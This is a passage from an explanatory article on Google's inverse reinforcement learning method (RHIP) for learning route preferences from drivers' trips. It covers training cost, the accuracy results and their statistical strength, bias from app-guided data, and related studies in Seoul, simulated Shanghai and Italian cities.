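Barnes and colleagues picked these places because they had the largest edge parameters in their regions, so they are not typical. But they show that a learned reward can have little to do with drivers' preferences. At the gate in Nottingham, the parameter cancelled a mistake in the data. Engineers can use such parameters to find places where the map needs checking. The team noticed that they often occurred on groups of edges affected by the same error, and suggested that future models could learn to correct each group together.

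### The cost of training

Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years on Nvidia V100 chips, released in 2017. That is 1.4 years on one chip, or about a day on 500. Without compression, training might have taken nearly four GPU-years, if compression sped it up as much worldwide as it did in the test cities.

Because training the worldwide model takes so much computation, the team chose most of its settings in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Cologne, Manila and Orlando. For the worldwide model, it varied only the horizon (10 or 100) and one of the learning rates. Settings that work in big cities may not be the best ones for rural areas, but testing this would have taken too much computation.

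The researchers also tried to speed up MaxEnt by testing standard tools from numerical linear algebra on artificial street grids. Arnoldi iteration, a more sophisticated alternative to the power iteration in MaxEnt's soft backups, failed because the values in the dominant eigenvector shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. If each segment has a reward of −1, a node 100 segments away has a value of around 10⁻⁴³. Arnoldi iteration's overall error looked small because it got the large values near the destination right, but its values further away were inaccurate and often negative. Turn probabilities at distant junctions depend on the ratios between these tiny values, so they were useless. Power iteration avoids the problem by working with logarithms, but the Arnoldi software had no logarithmic version.

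The second attempt replaced the roll-outs with a direct solution of a system of linear equations, which gives the same edge counts. This was accurate, and faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes, but it brought no benefit on larger ones. The compressed graphs in the test cities had about 85,000 nodes.

Future work could handle all trips to the same destination together, since they can share one round of planning, but each training step would then use a less varied mix of trips. It could also ignore roads far from any reasonable route, but these roads are different for every pair of endpoints.

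### Answering a request

After training, Google can serve routes without the recorded trips or RHIP. Its servers compute the reward of every edge in one large batch and save the results in an in-memory database. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward. Barnes and colleagues note that Google can prepare for this search by building contraction hierarchies, shortcuts that let the search skip minor roads in the middle of a long route.

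This search does not use the probabilities that RHIP uses in training. If 51% of drivers prefer one route and 49% another, and the model has learned this correctly, the search gives everyone the first route. Rewards computed in advance also go out of date. If someone starts locking a gate, the gate keeps its favourable reward until Google retrains the model or corrects the map.

The team decided against re-ranking the five or so routes from the existing planner, although this would have taken much less computation. A re-ranking system can't suggest a route that isn't on the list, whatever reward it learns. Tran and colleagues point out that a short list can also distort what the model learns, unless the training corrects for how the routes got onto it. In Nottingham, the penalty for private roads could well have kept the gated road off the list, and the directions would then have stayed the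 same however many trips people made through the gate.

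## How much routes improved, and whether that shows what drivers want

Barnes and colleagues tested the learned rewards on trips kept out of training. For each trip, they compared the driver's route with the highest-reward route between the same two points.

### Two ways to score a route

The route match rate, or accuracy, is the share of trips that the suggested route matches exactly, segment for segment. Intersection over union (IoU) gives partial credit by dividing the number of segments the two routes share by the number of distinct segments in both routes combined. Suppose a trip has 100 segments, and the suggested route uses 90 of them plus 10 others. This trip does not count as a match, but its IoU is 90/110, or about 0.82.

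Both measures treat the driver's route as the right answer. A suggested route that the driver would have preferred, had they known about it, scores no better than a bad one. The match rate also can't reach 100% when drivers making the same trip choose different routes, because the planner gives them all the same one. If drivers split 60–40 between two routes, the best possible match rate is 60%. Barnes and colleagues don't estimate the maximum for their data, so it is hard to tell how much the match rate could still improve.

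### The worldwide result

| Driving trips worldwide | Exact matches | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by predicted time | 38.9% | 0.654 |
| ETA+penalties | 42.8% | 0.691 |
| RHIP | 49.6% | 0.721 |

RHIP matched the driver's route on 6.8 percentage points more trips than ETA+penalties did, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%. This is a substantial improvement, since the hand-tuned penalties had added only 3.9 points to the match rate of the fastest route. Still, about half of drivers took a route that differed somewhere from RHIP's.

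Most of these differences were not trivial. Since an exact match has an IoU of 1, RHIP's average IoU on the remaining trips works out to about 0.45. Two 100-edge routes would get that score if they shared 62 edges. The equivalent average for ETA+penalties is 0.46. RHIP missed less often than ETA+penalties, but its misses were no closer on average.

For two-wheelers, the match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a reported gain of 24.1%. This figure comes from the test cities, and the team had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, although Barnes called the gain a global improvement in the blog post. The baseline, ETA+penalties, was also weaker for two-wheelers. It matched slightly fewer trips than the fastest route did (45.1%), perhaps because Google had tuned the penalties mainly for cars. In the same test cities, the relative gain for driving was 17.7%. The published match rates imply slightly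 different gains of 15.8% for driving worldwide and 24.3% for two-wheelers, but the differences are too small to matter.

### Where the improvement came from

In the nine test cities, the team trained four algorithms with four kinds of reward. ETA+penalties matched 42.7% of driving trips there, and the learned rewards matched the following shares:

| Algorithm | Linear | Neural network | One parameter per edge | Network plus edge parameters |
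|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMP | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| BIRL | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| MaxEnt | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The reward model mattered far more than the algorithm. Replacing linear rewards with the network plus edge parameters added 4.8 points with RHIP, while replacing MaxEnt with RHIP under those richer rewards added 0.2 points. Only MMP was clearly worse than the other algorithms, and with linear rewards it ended up slightly below its starting baseline. Yet MMP with edge parameters matched more trips than RHIP with a neural network.

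These results make it harder to conclude that the gain comes from learning drivers' preferences. A linear model learns general trade-offs, such as how many extra minutes people will drive to avoid an unpaved road. These trade-offs are close to what most people would call preferences, and they account for 2.8 of the 7.6 points RHIP gained over the baseline. The edge parameters account for much of the rest, but they can reflect map errors as well as preferences.

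The team also measured how much probability each model gave to the recorded routes, using the negative log-likelihood (lower is better). RHIP scored 3.6 with the neural network and 26.7 with edge parameters alone. If these are averages per trip, the first score corresponds to giving every recorded route a probability of about one in 36, and the second to about one in 400 billion. A few very badly predicted trips may account for much of the difference. But the model with edge parameters alone matched three percentage points more trips, so rewards can pick out a popular route well and still describe very poorly how drivers choose.

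### How certain RHIP's lead is

RHIP's lead over the next-best method was 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. In a validation set of 360,000 trips, 0.23 points is about 830 trips. The p-value was 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally accurate, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Barnes and colleagues describe both gains as statistically significant, but the threshold in their results table is 0.122, the p-value of the two-wheeler gain. They found no significant gain in IoU.

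They also argue, correctly, that these p-values are conservative. Their test assumes the two methods were tested on separate samples of trips, but both were tested on the same trips, and a trip that is easy for one method is probably easy for the other. A paired test would use only the trips that one method matched and the other missed. If these were 10% of all trips, for example, the driving gap would be more than four times its standard error, rather than about twice.

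The gap between these particular trained models may therefore be real. However, neither test accounts for random variation between training runs. Training a model again with the trips in a different order might change its accuracy by about as much as the gap, and the team reports only one score per method. The stronger argument for RHIP is that it trains much faster than MaxEnt, with accuracy that is about the same or better.

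### Use in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues write that Google applied the policy "to a large scale setting in Google Maps". In the blog post, Barnes adds that the reward model produced "intuitive wins" for users in live A/B experiments, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. He gives no figures, so it's unclear whether people followed the new suggestions more often, arrived sooner or noticed any difference. Google doesn't appear to have published results from these experiments since, or said whether the learned rewards now determine all its routes.

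Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same trips because Google can't release them without violating users' privacy. This is partly why Tran and colleagues classify the work as "emerging" evidence. They also call it a preprint, but that label is out of date because Barnes and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2024.

### When the app suggests the route

A more serious objection, from Tran and colleagues, is that the recorded routes may not reflect what the population prefers, because a platform helped select them. Every trip in Google's data comes from someone who had navigation switched on, and that driver may have taken a road because they liked it or because the app directed them onto it.

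Consider again the choice between Church Lane, which is a minute faster, and the bypass. Suppose that 60 out of 100 drivers follow whatever the app suggests. The other 40 choose for themselves, and 30 of them take the bypass. The recorded trips then depend heavily on the app:

| | Drivers on Church Lane | Drivers on the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| App suggests Church Lane | 70 | 30 |
| App suggests the bypass | 10 | 90 |

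If the app suggests the lane, a planner that keeps suggesting it gets a match rate of 70%. A planner that suggests the bypass gets only 30%, although three-quarters of the drivers who chose independently took the bypass. The learned rewards also wrongly favour the lane. With only two routes, MaxEnt infers from the 70–30 split a reward 0.85 higher for the lane, whereas those drivers' choices imply a reward 1.10 higher for the bypass.

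This could have distorted Google's results in either direction. If many drivers followed directions that agreed with ETA+penalties, the baseline's match rate is too high and the reported improvement is too small. But the baseline used fixed travel times, while the app's directions presumably also reflected traffic on the day, so drivers who followed them would often have departed from the baseline. The learned rewards could then have gained accuracy by reproducing the app's usual directions, making the improvement look larger than it is. The published results don't show which effect was stronger.

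Someone who drives the same way to work every day has little need for directions, so the data probably also over-represents drivers in unfamiliar places. These drivers have the least basis for choosing a route themselves.

Deployment can make the problem worse. In the example, a model trained on the 70–30 split will suggest the lane, and the next batch of trips will show the same split. If roadworks close the lane for a fortnight and Google retrains the model on trips from that period, the model will learn to suggest the bypass. After the lane reopens, 90 drivers in 100 will still take the bypass. The trips recorded after each round of training will appear to confirm that model's rewards, even though drivers' preferences haven't changed.

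Randomly varying the suggestions would help separate what drivers want from the app's influence. In the example, 30% of drivers abandon the lane when the app suggests it, but only 10% abandon the bypass when the app suggests it. Most drivers follow the app in both cases, but the difference shows that the independent drivers prefer the bypass. Google's A/B experiments presumably produced this kind of data.

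There is also good evidence that drivers do not simply obey the app, since many in Nottingham used the gated road despite the suggested detour. Trips that go against the app's advice are much more informative than trips that follow it, and they let the method correct the map. This is the best argument for learning from recorded routes. A planner can give people better directions without knowing why they prefer certain routes, if conditions stay roughly the same.

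Tran and colleagues propose a stricter test for models meant to predict what people will do when conditions change. Researchers would train the model before a new toll or road closure, then check, without retraining it, whether it predicts the routes people take afterwards. A model that had merely memorized which roads were popular would probably fail. Google's training and test trips came from the same two weeks, so most conditions would have been nearly identical in both.

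### Matching routes without recovering preferences

Two studies from 2026 try to learn more about individual drivers. In one, Kim and colleagues estimated a separate cost for every road on every trip, using 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul. A navigation company supplied the data, but its in-vehicle units recorded whenever the engine was running, not only while giving directions. The researchers still found it hard to tell which trips navigation had guided.

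The researchers' neural network predicts a penalty for each road from the time of day, the traffic, the land use around both ends of the trip, and the driver's past habits, such as how sharply they accelerate. A planner then finds the route with the lowest total penalty. A small change in the penalties usually doesn't change this route, so the error provides no gradient for training. The researchers instead compare the lowest-penalty routes under two slightly different sets of penalties and use the difference as an approximate gradient.

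The predicted routes had an average IoU of 0.666, against 0.445 for an existing IRL method. The comparison, if anything, favored the IRL method, which was scored on the best of 30 sampled routes. Data on driving habits contributed little to this result, since the IoU was still 0.660 without it. Removing the rule that keeps the learned costs close to average travel times reduced the IoU much further, to 0.505. Driving habits were more useful on a subset of 3,668 trips, chosen because drivers had taken many different routes between the same points. Removing the habit data reduced the IoU on these trips from 0.835 to 0.801.

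The learned costs also suggest explanations for individual choices. One driver took a 13.6-minute route when the fastest took 11.5 minutes. According to the model, the driver perceived the fastest route as taking 25.9 minutes and the chosen one as taking 17.7. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a congested motorway on-ramp and a stretch where streams of traffic cross. That is plausible, but the driver might also have wanted to pass a particular shop. The model has to express every motive as perceived travel time, and the researchers had only vehicle data, so they couldn't check their explanation against the driver's own account.

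Simulated drivers avoid this difficulty because researchers know their true preferences. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drivers on a Shanghai road network of 714 segments. Each driver assigned weights to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (short travel times), and always took the best route according to those weights. The researchers then used a version of MaxEnt to recover the weights from the drivers' behaviour.

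The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were clearly wrong. For one driver, the results were:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weight | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads in their network tend to save both time and fuel, so the algorithm can shift weight from one to the other without changing which route is best. When they compared random pairs of routes, including many that no driver would choose, the learned weights for this driver agreed with the true ones about 95% of the time. The remaining errors could become important on roads that save time but not fuel. For example, a route planner using the learned weights could steer this driver away from a fast new motorway because high speeds burn more fuel, even though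 the driver doesn't care about saving fuel.

This was an unusually favourable test. The simulated drivers never made mistakes, and the algorithm was given the three things they cared about and their complete policies rather than a sample of trips. Google's team had none of these advantages. If a perfect match can leave the inferred preferences wrong under such conditions, a match rate of 49.6% on real trips can't establish that they are right.

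### Effects on city traffic

Even a planner that matched every driver's preferences would leave out the delay and pollution that each driver causes for others. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps and other services. They varied the share of drivers following the suggestions from zero to 100%, while the rest took randomly altered versions of the fastest route. In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced the number of road segments in use by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and service. With everyone using Google Maps, carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly a fifth in Milan, but in Rome high adoption raised them by about 2% compared with no adoption. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed a similar pattern to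 the other services, because many drivers sent along the same efficient road can congest it. The simulations did not include routes based on rewards learned by IRL, which might spread drivers out more than fastest routes do, or concentrate them on already popular roads.
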